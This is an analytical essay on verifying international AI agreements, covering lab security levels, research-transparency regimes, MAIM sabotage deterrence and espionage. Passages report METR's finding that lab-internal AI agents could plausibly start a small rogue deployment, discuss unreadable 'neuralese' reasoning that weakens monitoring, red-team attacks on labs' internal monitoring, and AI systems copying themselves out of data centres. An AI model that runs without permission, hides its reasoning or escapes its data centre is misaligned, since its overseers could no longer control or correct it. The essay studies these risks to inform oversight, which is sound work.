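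Several of these protections would also damage the evidence a verifier needs. At the fourth level, labs set copies of sensitive data to expire, but an audit that re-runs old work requires them to keep the data. They also plant false information to trace leaks, which could mislead an inspector who interviews staff. And if each researcher knows only one part of a project, none of them can say whether the whole run was legal. Other measures at the same level would help, such as reproducible builds and storage that nobody can overwrite.

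An agreement could therefore demand more security for weights than for methods. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that a lab might reasonably choose level 4 for weights and level 2 for methods. This combination is good for a verifier because the weights, which a covert project could use immediately, would stay behind hardware limits that barely interfere with inspection, and the lab would avoid the practices that most confuse an audit. However, more methods would leak, so the parties would have to lower any cap on compute sooner.

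### Would labs have to rebuild?

Thiergart and colleagues concentrate on measures that take years to prepare and that labs cannot retrofit on short notice. If labs build them without monitoring in mind, some will still be easy to adapt later. Within weeks, a lab can change how long it keeps records or who receives its chip inventory. Buildings are harder to adapt, because every cable that passes through the shielding must leave it intact. To add a monitored cable later, the lab would have to open the shield, reseal it and test it.

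Chips could cause the longest delay. The draft requires chips to encrypt everything they send one another, so a verifier's tap on those links would still produce valid hashes, but of encrypted data. Auditors could compare a training step with the record only if the lab could supply the keys or the unencrypted data in the guarded room. If chip makers design the keys so that nobody can release them, this kind of audit may require another generation of chips.

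The draft gives no costs, so any estimate is rough. Cankaya's target for monitoring equipment is 1 to 10 per cent of the cost of the hardware it monitors, or $30 million to $300 million for a site with $3 billion of chips. Installing it could also mean closing the site. If the chips last four years, they lose about $2 million in value each day, so a 90-day closure would waste about $185 million. Including an empty room for three racks, spare cable ducts and space for taps in the original plans would probably cost far less.

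A security team might object that a thief could use an opening built for a verifier, and that the agreement may never be reached. The lab could address both concerns by keeping the ducts sealed and installing no foreign equipment until a treaty required it. Thiergart and colleagues already take this approach to SL5 itself, preparing the slow parts early so that labs could activate the rest within six months. They have invited comments on the draft, so a later version could include provisions for monitors.

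## Would publishing AI research work better than protecting it?

Keeping training methods from the most capable states would burden researchers heavily, and the methods might leak anyway. *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by a group of forecasters called the AI Futures Project, recommends giving up the attempt. It describes a hypothetical deal, Plan A, in which the United States and China slow AI development and reach superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) only around 2040. Labs would publish nearly all their research but keep their model weights secure.

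### Four regimes

The AI Futures Project compares Plan A's regime with three alternatives. The first three regimes below depend on both governments knowing where almost all AI chips are. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains that the two governments would jointly control the supply of new chips, trace old ones through sales records and move them all to licensed data centres. Each side's auditors could inspect the data centres on the other's territory.

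Under *total research transparency*, American and Chinese auditors and monitoring devices make sure every research data centre logs what it does. The logs go into two stores. The first, sealed even from the lab's own staff, holds the weights, the intermediate numbers a model computes, and some of the data and settings. The second holds everything else, including code, prompts and the models' written reasoning. Anyone can request material from the second store, and whatever leaves the building is copied to a public database. A limit on outgoing data protects the weights. Members of the public can also rent chips in the research centres and run experiments on unfinished models, with the same access as the lab's researchers.

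*Filtered transparency* puts the researchers and their chips inside a guarded perimeter. Auditors from both countries work there too and write reports, which both sides approve and may redact before release. Researchers can go home, and the AI Futures Project expects most leaks to come through them. *Algorithmic security* prevents such leaks by keeping researchers and auditors on site and cutting them off from the outside world. Their governments then have to take the auditors' word, because almost no evidence can leave.

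The fourth regime bans AI research that needs a lot of computing, much as MIRI's draft treaty would. With no large-scale research to inspect, the verifier needs only physical inspections and declarations of computing.

| Regime | Who sees the methods | What stays sealed | How the other state checks | Estimated leak of methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Everyone | Weights, some data and settings | Auditors, monitoring devices and public logs | 67% |
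| Filtered transparency | Researchers and auditors on site | Weights, and whatever the two sides redact | Auditors, who can report home | 47% |
| Algorithmic security | Researchers and auditors confined to the site | Nearly everything | Auditors, who can report very little | 14% |
| Ban on compute-intensive research | Nobody new, since large-scale research stops | Existing weights and methods | Declarations and inspections | No estimate |

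In the first three regimes, the weights still have to be moved from research centres to the separate data centres that serve customers. The AI Futures Project wants the weights sealed, both to prevent misuse and to keep covert projects from getting them.

### What a leak would be worth

The percentages are the AI Futures Project's guesses at how much algorithmic progress would reach outsiders, and they depend on what kind of progress labs make. People can describe a new model architecture to one another, so publication gives it away and even a closed site may not contain it. An improvement that comes as a very large dataset is harder to smuggle out and can stay in the sealed store, which is why the estimate for total transparency is that about two-thirds of progress would leak rather than all of it. The AI Futures Project calls the figures very rough, says its members are not security experts,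 and asks security experts to make better forecasts. It also wants to know how quickly methods would leak, which matters because a three-year-old method is worth much less to a cheat than a new one.

A simple calculation gives a sense of the stakes. Suppose better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor *g* each year, and a share *f* of that progress leaks. If *f* applies to the exponent, a covert project's chips become more productive each year by a factor of

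gᶠ.

With g = 3, the rate in the estimates cited earlier, the leaks add up as follows.

| Regime | Gain from leaks in one year | Gain in five years | What 1,000 hidden chips could then match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | 2.1 times | 40 times | 40,000 chips using today's methods |
| Filtered transparency | 1.7 times | 13 times | 13,000 |
| Algorithmic security | 1.2 times | 2.2 times | 2,200 |

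The comparison that makes publication look reckless assumes that research continues at the same pace in all three regimes. Under the AI Futures Project's proposal, regulators would defend against leaks mainly by holding back algorithmic research, so that there are fewer new methods to leak. They would let labs improve their models mostly by using more chips, which a covert project cannot copy. If progress slowed from 3x a year to 2.2x under total transparency, a covert project would gain no more than under filtered transparency at the old pace. Matching algorithmic security would require slowing progress to about 1.3x a year. Regulators could slow research under the other regimes too, so these figures favour publication only if publication makes the slowdown easier to achieve.

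### Why openness might restrain a race

The AI Futures Project thinks publishing would work better. A lab's main advantage over its competitors is its methods, so each lab has reason to look for better ones. If everyone could see a new method at once, finding it first would be worth much less. For example, some labs might want to develop "neuralese", a design in which a model reasons in numbers that people cannot read instead of in written words. Many researchers think readable reasoning helps them catch a misbehaving model, but a lab might still work on neuralese in secret for fear that a competitor was doing the same. If logs were public, the lab could see that no competitor was working on it, and would gain little by starting.

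Publication would also let far more people check for violations. A party that wants to cheat can learn what a small team of auditors looks for, but it cannot predict how thousands of outsiders will analyze the same logs. Many of those outsiders would work for competing labs, which have the expertise and the motive to expose a violation. Governments would no longer have to rely on the companies they regulate for technical advice.

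However, these readers can only examine what is in the logs. A competitor's engineer might notice that a run declared as a small experiment looks like the start of a large one, but she cannot tell whether the log leaves out another run. Because publishing the logs does not ensure that they are complete or accurate, Plan A still needs the chip counts, auditors and monitoring devices that a more secretive agreement would need.

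### What METR could ask the labs

The best recent evidence on how secrecy hampers outside scrutiny comes from the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) by METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and answered questions about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR examined whether AI agents inside the labs could start a "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one but could not make it hard to shut down.

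The METR researcher who ran the process wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that METR had to work out its argument before it saw the evidence, because each item in its questionnaire needed an obvious connection to the risk that a model might act against its developers' wishes. METR could ask whether a lab used neuralese, which all four labs said they did not, but it could not ask for a detailed description of a lab's training process, which might have revealed something nobody had thought of. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers. For months, only a few people at METR could see everything the labs had disclosed, and when a wider group discussed it, they raised many new considerations.

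The labs could also redact what they had shared, or withdraw without anyone announcing it at any point before they approved the use of their information. METR acknowledges that it needed good relations with the labs and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither central nor easy to defend. But it kept control of the final text, and says the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions except where the report notes otherwise.

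For an agreement between states, the silent exit would be the worst of these conditions, since a cheating government would use it. A treaty could make access compulsory and withdrawal public without requiring labs to publish any research. It could also send people to the labs instead of questionnaires. METR's *Updates* records that one of its employees spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring, and that in October 2026 a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, did the same at OpenAI. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities. The researcher on Planned Obsolescence prefers total transparency but expects the world to settle for something like these embedded assessments.

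METR's experience is better evidence for open-ended access than for publication. Most of the difficulties came from narrow questions and limits on whom the assessors could talk to. Auditors under filtered transparency would have neither problem inside the perimeter, but they could not consult the wider scientific community.

### What publication would cost

The most serious objection is that a covert project could use everything the labs published. In *AI 2040*, a hidden Chinese project has computing equal to about 500,000 H100s, while the world has the equivalent of 200 million, roughly half of it used for AI research. The AI Futures Project argues that such a project would fall far behind however much it read. *Additional research for Plan A*, a companion post, estimates with 80 per cent confidence that China could hide between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing if it began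 a year before the deal, though members of the team disagreed about this and remain very uncertain. Koopmanschap and Barten's rough count left about 5 per cent of chips untraced.

The reply is stronger for an agreement meant to stop anyone from getting ahead than for one meant to stop anyone from gaining a capability. At the speed used in earlier examples, 500,000 H100s could perform 10²⁷ FLOP in 58 days. A project with that many chips would be a minor competitor in Plan A, where legal projects keep growing, but it could exceed even the highest of the proposed caps in that time. Several readers of *AI 2040* also fear that someone will publish an algorithm so efficient that a dangerous model could run on modest hardware, or that new methods will make the open models people have already downloaded much more capable. One reader answered that secrecy would not be safe either, because if only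 Washington and Beijing had such an algorithm, each could run it in secret and suspect the other of doing so.

Publication also can't be undone if the deal collapses, whereas governments that start with filtered transparency can release more later. The AI Futures Project accepts the extra leakage because it worries more about bad regulation than about covert projects. That judgement is reasonable if the deal lasts, but it would be safer to publish the most useful methods only after the chip count has proved reliable.

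The United States would also give up part of its lead. In *The Hidden AI Frontier*, Delaney and Acharya (2025) call the labs' unreleased models America's greatest technological advantage. They warn that if China stole a model that could automate research, its superior energy supply could help it overtake the United States. They want labs to tell the US government more about these models while guarding them better against everyone else. That would improve domestic oversight but give China no information it could use to verify US compliance with an agreement.

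In terms of Coe and Vaynman's trade-off, publishing a lab's methods would make each later inspection less risky for the lab, because inspectors could no longer steal them. But the lab would already have revealed those methods to every competitor as well as to the inspecting state. A country that is behind would find this attractive. The leader would have to value restraint more than its advantage in methods, though it would keep any advantage in chips that the deal allowed.

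Publication would destroy some of the companies' most valuable property. The AI Futures Project counts the resulting fall in research spending as a benefit. Some readers doubted that spending would fall so far, because a lab can still profit from being first with a new method, and might turn to methods that work only with its own data or hardware. Researchers also like to publish. One reader reported that one of the plan's authors had conceded the point about spending on a podcast and agreed that slowing algorithmic progress must depend mostly on regulation, not transparency. That weakens the argument that publication would slow research enough to make up for the methods it reveals.

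Labs might also avoid research that could embarrass them, such as tests of whether their models deceive people. The AI Futures Project admits that total transparency could encourage this kind of "safety theater", because a lab could not keep a bad result to itself. Milder reporting duties could also give developers a reason not to look for risks, according to PulseAugur's *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks*, a machine-written summary of a 2025 note by METR. One remedy it gives is to share some findings only with governments, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries. An agreement could also specify which tests a lab must run, so that a missing result would be a breach.

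Another weakness of full transparency is that it does not settle which research is allowed. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, discusses a scene from the plan in which a Chinese lab finds a promising way for models to keep learning after release. American experts want it banned and Chinese regulators do not, so the two presidents argue by telephone until they reach a bargain. The critique points out that agreements normally set out a procedure for such disputes. One of the plan's authors replied that he would welcome a better procedure, but that transparency and case-by-case bargaining would still improve on the present. Not having to write the rules in advance is an advantage for science but a mixed blessing for verification, because an auditor cannot report a breach of a rule that does not exist.

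### What openly released weights reveal

Many Chinese labs, including DeepSeek, publish the weights of their models, while the leading American labs mostly keep theirs secret. Plan A would require American labs to publish methods they now hide and bar Chinese labs from releasing the weights of their most advanced models. One of its authors has said that the plan would still work without the ban on open weights.

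A verifier who has a model's weights file can count the weights, see how the model is built and run any test on it without a guarded room or the lab's permission. This is nearly ideal for an agreement that requires tests on released models. She can also check whether a service is using the published model by trying to reproduce its answers on her own machines.

She can't tell from the file how much computing the training took. Training the trillion-weight model in the earlier examples would have taken 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP on 10 trillion tokens and 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP on 40 trillion. The file would be the same size in both cases, so a verifier enforcing a cap of 10²⁶ would need the number of tokens and some proof of it. The file also doesn't record failed runs or any stronger model that the lab used to generate the training data.

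Above all, a lab chooses which models to release. A lab that published one model every few months could be training a larger one in secret, and the published files would not reveal it, or how many chips the country has. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that 660,000 H100 equivalents (with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million) had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's computing power. The Institute for Progress put the smuggled share at 22 per cent. A verifier would need a more certain count, which she could not get from DeepSeek's weights.

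Releasing weights does not show that a company develops AI carefully either. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing safety grades to DeepSeek and the French company Mistral, which both release weights, and to the American company xAI.

### Which disclosures are worth most

Labs could publish much less than Plan A asks and still help a verifier. The table compares some possible disclosures. Its judgements are inferred from the checking methods described earlier.

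| Disclosure | What it helps to verify | What a rival learns |
|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity and use at each site | That declared work accounts for all the chips | Little more than satellites show, plus how busy the site is |
| Total computing for each large run | That the run stayed under a cap | How ambitious the lab is |
| Type of architecture, as a yes or no | That the lab avoids a banned design, such as neuralese | One fact about the lab's direction |
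| Risk reports | That the lab ran required tests and acted on them | What its models can do and where its safeguards are weak |
| How much AI contributes to the lab's research | That AI is not speeding up research beyond an agreed limit | How fast the lab may progress |
| Training code | That the software obeys the rules | The methods themselves |

Publishing compute totals would help verification the most for the least loss of secrecy. The totals can be used both to check a compute cap and for compute accounting, and they reveal little because outsiders can already estimate a site's capacity. A lab should leave out the number of training tokens, since others could combine it with the compute total to estimate the size of the model. The total also has to come from a meter or monitor that the verifier trusts, because otherwise the verifier would be relying on the lab's own claim.

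Labs can easily disclose what type of architecture they use, but proving it is harder. The four labs' assurances to METR about neuralese would not satisfy a rival government, which would want auditors to read the code or a guarded computer to check it. Risk reports do little to enforce a compute limit, but they matter more in an agreement about testing. Outsiders can review them, as METR has done with parts of Anthropic's.

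Labs are already releasing some figures on how AI speeds up their research. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that by mid-August its median researcher, ranked by use of AI agents, was using more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. The company promised to keep reporting its progress while protecting "security and proprietary information". A rival could use such figures to judge how soon the next model might arrive, but it could not confirm them, and OpenAI decides what to count.

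Governments could begin with the less sensitive disclosures while improving security for model weights. The Institute for Progress recommends work on both in a list of proposals to the US government. It calls for agreed guidelines on protecting weights from theft, tested first in a government facility, and for using the dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. Neither step would require a lab to publish a training method, and governments could still decide to publish methods later.

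## Does hardened security weaken deterrence that depends on watching rivals?

Better protection for model weights also keeps out foreign intelligence services. Without an agreement, spying may be a government's only way to learn whether a rival is about to pull far ahead. One of the most debated proposals for restraining a race between AI powers depends on such spying succeeding, so hardened labs could undermine it.

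*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The paper argues that a state that built superintelligence could use it to dominate its rivals, or could lose control of it and put everyone at risk. Rivals would therefore sabotage the project before it was finished, and a government that expected this would have little to gain by starting. Unlike nuclear deterrence, which threatens retaliation after an attack, MAIM threatens to stop the project in advance.

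### The escalation ladder

Hendrycks and colleagues want both sides to know in advance how sabotage might escalate, so that neither mistakes a limited attack for the start of a war. The table follows the steps in their example, from mildest to most violent. The last column is an inference, except for burial, which they discuss.

| Step | Examples | What would block it |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading staff messages; hacking phones | Isolated networks; closely vetted staff |
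| Covert sabotage | Stealing weights; quietly spoiling a training run; making chips fail more often | Isolated networks; checks on code and data |
| Overt cyberattack | Deleting code; disabling a power plant | Isolated networks; a separate power supply |
| Physical attack | Striking data centres or their power plants | Burying the site |
| Wider hostilities | Attacking many data centres; threatening unrelated assets | Nothing a lab can install |

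To use this ladder, a state has to know which project to attack and when, and the attack has to work. Hendrycks and colleagues think both conditions hold today. At most companies, they say, a spy needs only an undisclosed flaw in Slack or the iPhone, and nobody can defend an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. Burying one would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and push the cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars. Saboteurs could also strike during construction.

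They also want states to preserve this vulnerability. Their model is the 1972 ABM Treaty, which limited missile defences so that neither superpower could hope to survive a nuclear war it started. States could similarly agree not to fortify their data centres.

Hardened security is a problem for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) even if nobody buries their data centres. Isolated networks and loyal staff block covert sabotage, the lowest level of escalation, but don't stop missiles. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, deterrence would rest on ballistic attacks alone, "a dangerously unstable situation". A government that could no longer secretly sabotage a training run would have to choose between bombing a data centre and doing nothing.

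### Can a lab keep out terrorists but not spies?

Hendrycks and colleagues want labs to improve their security, but only up to a point. Under the heading "Superpower-Proof Information Security Is Implausible", they propose defences against "well-resourced terrorist organizations and ideological insider threats", but not against the most capable states, which is close to SL3 on RAND's scale. Going further could take years, and American labs would lose much of their talent, since Chinese nationals make up at least a tenth of the researchers at most of these labs. The remaining staff would have to move to an isolated site. They conclude that "such measures would be ineffective, self-destructive, and heighten MAIM escalation risks".

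A lab would find it hard to stop at this middle level, because criminals and spies can exploit the same flaw in a chat program. States still have more money and patience, but AI is eroding their advantage. Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, an opinion piece, quotes General Joshua Rudd, head of the US National Security Agency, as saying that Anthropic's Mythos model "broke into almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks, but in hours". If so, a small group with such a model might attempt attacks that once required a state's resources, and a lab that raised its defences to match would also shut out many foreign spies.

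Insiders pose the same difficulty. Vetting that catches an employee who wants to publish the weights on principle may also catch one who spies for another country, and the two may even be the same kind of person. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* says that most of the spies in the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, acted from ideology, and suggests that belief in open-source software could motivate AI spies.

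The idea is more workable if the lab protects some secrets more strictly than others. Terrorists would want the weights, but a rival government that only wants to be sure nobody is making a bid for dominance just needs to know what the clusters are doing. The lab could guard the weights against everyone and show the rival its records of how the clusters are used. This is safer than leaving security gaps for the rival's spies, because the lab can choose who sees its records, while anyone might find the gaps.

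### Four reasons why progress is hard to see

A lab's progress may be hard to judge even when its security is poor. Jason Ross Arnold's essay *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) gives four reasons.

States may watch the wrong things. MAIM's proponents concentrate on chips, computing and data centres, but a lab can also advance through better algorithms, designs or use of data. Arnold's example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model that appeared in January 2025 and cost much less to develop than the leading American models. According to *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025), it matched recent American reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and caused "something of a panic" in the United States. Arnold quotes The Cipher Brief, a security publication, which reported that senior officials from the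 Biden and Trump administrations professed surprise and took this as a sign that American intelligence had given no warning.

DeepSeek-R1 is good evidence that an observer who counts chips can miss an advance in methods. It is weaker evidence that spies could not have discovered the advance, because The Cipher Brief saw that the people whom intelligence agencies advise were surprised and inferred that the agencies had failed. R1 also only caught up with American models, so observers did not miss a bid for dominance.

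Arnold's second reason is that a breakthrough could come too suddenly for a rival to recognise it and respond, as MAIM requires. Fear of this could make both sides attack early, since each would expect the other to strike once it suspected a breakthrough and would want to strike first.

Development is also dispersed. Arnold counts at least a dozen American labs working on frontier models, some with many sites, plus several in Europe. He thinks spying is easier for China, because Western labs are poorly guarded and China's authoritarian system gives it more ways to catch spies. American intelligence has one advantage, which is that leading Chinese companies increasingly release their models openly.

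Finally, espionage can cause a crisis. A spy who checks how close a lab is to superintelligence can also steal the methods for building it, and the victim cannot tell which she came to do. Each side also has a motive to spread false information that understates its progress, so that rivals don't sabotage it.

Such errors could lead a state to ignore a real threat or attack a harmless project. Arnold imagines China buying chips for a national cloud service and American officials mistaking the purchase for preparations to surge ahead. Automated surveillance can add to the confusion. The Standard's editorial *Beyond the shadow war* says an automated military surveillance system recently misidentified a commercial Chinese container ship as a secret carrier of nuclear materials.

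Even good intelligence produces mostly false alarms when real threats are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 of 1,000 projects are real bids for dominance, and that analysts raise an alarm over 80 per cent of these and 10 per cent of the harmless ones:

real alarms = 0.8 × 50 = 40

false alarms = 0.1 × 950 = 95

chance that an alarm is real = 40 ÷ (40 + 95) ≈ 30 per cent.

A state that acted on every alarm would sabotage more than two harmless projects for each dangerous one.

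### The reply, and a warning about hardening

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, agree that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely. They argue that this problem isn't specific to MAIM, because states racing to superintelligence would misjudge each other under any policy. In their view, MAIM at least adds an agreed escalation ladder, discussion of red lines and, in time, verification. They also cite projections that autonomous AI research would take months to years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond.

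That answers Arnold's second point better than the others. If states will misjudge each other anyway, it matters a lot whether they have promised to sabotage what alarms them.

Hendrycks and Khoja also advise states not to harden AI projects against sabotage "in ways that could be seen as a drastic escalation". They argue that if a rival did so while refusing demands for transparency, other states would have "ample confirmation of the rival's belligerent intentions". Judging a rival's intentions this way is dangerous, because protection against theft looks much the same as protection against sabotage. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, also suggests cutting a data centre's external connections to stop an AI system from copying itself to outside computers. A foreign observer could easily mistake this precaution for aggression.

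### Which red lines can a rival see?

A red line is the act that would trigger sabotage. Hendrycks suggests drawing it at an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI systems do AI research without human involvement. Three critiques question whether anyone could recognise that moment from abroad.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) wrote the earliest of these critiques, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, for RAND. Hendrycks and Khoja describe them as fearing that a state would attack too soon because of poor intelligence. They also describe them as doubting that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone, because a government loses the same thing whether it gives up its project or has it sabotaged. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat is useful even against a determined rival, who would have to spend money on hardening that could have gone into research.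 This answer is hard to reconcile with the concern about poor intelligence, because the hardening that slows the rival also hides what it is doing.

In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis tests MAIM against a checklist for deterrence, which requires that the party making the threat can monitor the red line. He thinks an intelligence recursion fails this test because labs hand over research to AI gradually and no single step looks like crossing the line. OpenAI's figures on its researchers' use of AI agents illustrate the problem, since this kind of spending can rise every month without passing any obvious limit. Labs also struggle to predict what their own next model will be able to do, and a foreign agency would know even less.

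Abecassis also argues that the reasoning is circular. Hendrycks and colleagues say the threat of sabotage gives a state leverage to demand inspections. But to threaten sabotage over a red line, the state must be able to see when its rival crosses it, which requires the inspections. The only way out he sees is to threaten something unrelated to AI, which he thinks states would resist as blackmail. The problem is worst when labs are well guarded. While they are leaky, a state can get its first evidence through espionage and then use the threat of sabotage to obtain more.

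He also doubts that sabotage would stop a project. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached, and in the war games he has seen, sabotage slowed AI development on both sides without halting it. He would draw red lines much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that transparency could eventually support earlier lines, and that a line need not be exact to deter. Lab secrecy matters less if the line is a large concentration of chips, because satellites and sales records can reveal one whatever the lab conceals. It matters more if the line depends on how much of a lab's research is automated, which only someone with access to the lab can tell.

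Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, compare MAIM with nuclear deterrence on seven points, including red lines and visibility. A missile launch is unmistakable, but a government that can see a data centre may still be unable to judge how dangerous the AI project there is. Training could also move to concealed or scattered sites. They note that in 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so a country that hacked an American data centre would be taking an enormous risk. Hendrycks and Khoja cite much the same American position to argue that vague red lines work, since no one has tested it by attacking the power grid. Both readings are plausible, and together they suggest that the threat of retaliation could protect a data centre better than the threat of sabotage under MAIM could restrain the AI project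 inside.

Wildeford and Delaney describe an alternative for the United States: harden its AI projects, make their progress hard for rivals to judge, and promise massive retaliation for any attack. They call it risky but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear red lines. An unnamed commenter defending MAIM below their article concedes that limited visibility makes it less stable than nuclear deterrence. The commenter doesn't see this as a serious problem at a time of "terrible security and few frontier datacenters" but says it will need attention later, which suggests that MAIM works best while labs are badly protected.

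### What spies could establish about a training run

The debate over MAIM is about sabotage, but intelligence gathering could equally help verify an agreement. Baker and colleagues count it as one of their six layers of verification. Intelligence services collect information in three main ways, each of which would reveal different things about a training run. The entries below are inferences.

| Method | What it could show | What would defeat it |
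|---|---|---|
| Human intelligence (informants) | Why the lab began the run and whether it lied about it | Staff who each know only one part of the project |
| Cyber intelligence (hacking) | Code, job records and the amount of computing used | Isolated networks; planted files |
| Signals intelligence (intercepted communications) | Orders to start a run; contact between a known site and a hidden one | Encryption; instructions given in person |

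Espionage is most useful for finding hidden data centres, the task inspectors handle worst. Inspectors can only visit sites they know about, whereas one technician at a secret cluster could reveal its existence. Espionage also needs nobody's consent. But it can't provide steady assurance, because an intelligence service that receives no reports of hidden data centres can't tell whether there are none or it has lost its sources.

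Intelligence can also be false. When Soviet scientists received the American design for a plutonium bomb, they had to consider that the FBI might have planted it, and the programme's leaders had reason to believe they would be killed if a test failed. The scientists became confident only because two spies had independently supplied the same design. An analyst who reads in a stolen file that a lab has stopped training faces the same uncertainty, and labs that plant false information to trace leaks would add to it.

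Governments find it harder still to show such evidence to anyone else. In a project called Venona, American codebreakers learned from Soviet cables that the physicist Ted Hall had spied on the Manhattan Project. Hall did not confess under questioning. The government would not reveal that it was reading the cables and could not use secret evidence in court, so it let him go. Venona also exposed the physicist Klaus Fuchs. A British investigator told Fuchs that the security service was certain of his guilt, without saying how it knew, and he confessed after several interviews.

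A state caught cheating is more likely to deny it, as the atomic spy Theodore Hall did, than to confess, as Klaus Fuchs did. If its accuser publishes an intercepted message, the state can call the message a forgery and stop using the channel it came from. Third countries, which might have to join in sanctions, could not judge who was right, and many remember that intelligence agencies were wrong about Iraq's weapons.

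An agreement could reduce this problem by letting each side choose some inspection sites without giving a reason. Spies would then tell the inspectors where to look, and the inspectors' findings could be made public. It would also help if a verifier already held a hash of a lab's job record, as described earlier. The lab would then find it almost impossible to disown a stolen copy that matched the hash, though using the copy would show the lab that it had a spy.

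### Would leaky labs reassure each other?

If espionage can support an agreement, perhaps labs should stay easy to spy on. When each country can read the other's secrets, neither can pull far ahead unnoticed, and both might accept inspectors more readily because they have less to hide. The commenter who defends MAIM adds that stealing weights is arguably itself a form of sabotage, since it narrows the lead that makes a rival's project threatening. A reader of *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* argues that a lab that knows nothing about its competitors has to assume they are at least level with it, and so will spend as little as it can on safety.

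Hall would have agreed. He told his Soviet contacts that their country should keep up with progress on the bomb so that it could not be blackmailed at a peace conference. Half a century later, he wrote that the world had moved from a perilous imbalance to the slightly less perilous state of mutual assured destruction.

Soviet spies made up less than 0.1 per cent of the Manhattan Project's staff, yet they passed on about 10,000 pages of technical material. The historian David Holloway estimates that without them the Soviet Union would have tested its first bomb in 1951 or 1952, not 1949. The historian Michael Gordin doubts that the spies saved any time, because Soviet scientists checked everything so laboriously, but he accepts that they greatly reduced uncertainty.

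Greater confidence did not make Stalin more cautious. In 1948 he refused to support a North Korean invasion of the South because he feared American intervention, but in 1950 he agreed, partly because he believed his new weapons would keep the Americans out. The discovery in 1946 that the physicist Alan Nunn May had spied for the Soviet Union may also have made an agreement on international control of nuclear weapons less likely.

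One case cannot settle the matter, and models of technological races differ on whether espionage increases the danger. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* describes one by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, in which danger is greatest when rivals are hostile, know about each other's work and have similar capabilities. Espionage tends to bring about all three conditions. In another, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, a laggard far behind a hated leader may take risks with safety because it has no other way to win, so theft that narrowed the gap could sometimes reduce the danger. In both models, hostility increases the danger.

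Leaks are also a poor way to reassure a rival, because the lab doesn't know what the rival has seen. A government that wants to show restraint can't assume a foreign spy has read the right file, and it would expel any spy it discovered. Espionage also discloses far too much for the detection it provides, because a spy takes whatever she can reach. If Arnold is right that Western labs are easier to penetrate, leaks would reassure Beijing more than Washington.

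### Three worlds and the passage between them

Stronger security and agreed monitoring can come together or separately, which gives three situations to compare.

| | Leaky labs, no treaty | Hardened labs, no treaty | Hardened labs, agreed monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a rival knows | A lot, but unevenly and with some of it false | The size of the largest sites and little else | Whether the lab is keeping the agreed limits |
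| What it can steal | Weights and methods | Some methods | Some methods |
| What it can do when alarmed | Spy further; quiet sabotage | Threaten or use force | Ask for an inspection |
| Main danger | Theft speeds up every project and weights spread | Each side assumes the worst | The monitoring misses a covert project |

The third is clearly the best of these if the monitoring works. The first is bad but gives an alarmed government something to do short of war. A simple calculation shows why the passage from the first to the second may be worse than either. Let *p* be the chance that a rival's project is a real bid for dominance, *L* the loss if it succeeds, *s* the chance that sabotage stops it and *C* the cost of sabotage, including retaliation. A state that attacks at once gains, on average,

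p × s × L − C.

If it waits for proof, it can spare the harmless projects and attack only a real bid. It then gains

p × (s′ × L − C),

where s′ is the chance that sabotage will still work by then. Suppose that L is 100, C is 20 and s is 80 per cent, and that an alarm has just raised p to 30 per cent, as in the earlier example.

| Choice | Average gain |
|---|---|
| Attack now | 4 |
| Wait, if sabotage will still work 80 per cent of the time | 18 |
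| Wait, if hardening will cut that to 25 per cent | 1.5 |

The state is better off waiting while the lab stays vulnerable, but once it expects the lab to harden, it is better off attacking now, even though the project is probably harmless. In practice the pressure to attack early may be stronger, because hardening would also make the proof harder to get. Hendrycks and Khoja see a similar danger with countries that have weak AI programmes, such as Russia, which might prefer preventive war if they lost hope of disrupting their rivals' projects or stealing their models.

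Inspection changes the result by changing *p*. Suppose inspectors visit every project that sets off an alarm, and find evidence against 90 per cent of the real bids and, by mistake, 5 per cent of the harmless projects. Of the 135 projects that set off alarms in the example, they would clear about 94, of which only about 4 would be real bids. Clearance would therefore lower the chance that a project was a real bid from 30 per cent to about 4 per cent, and a rival that attacked a cleared project would expect to lose far more than it gained.

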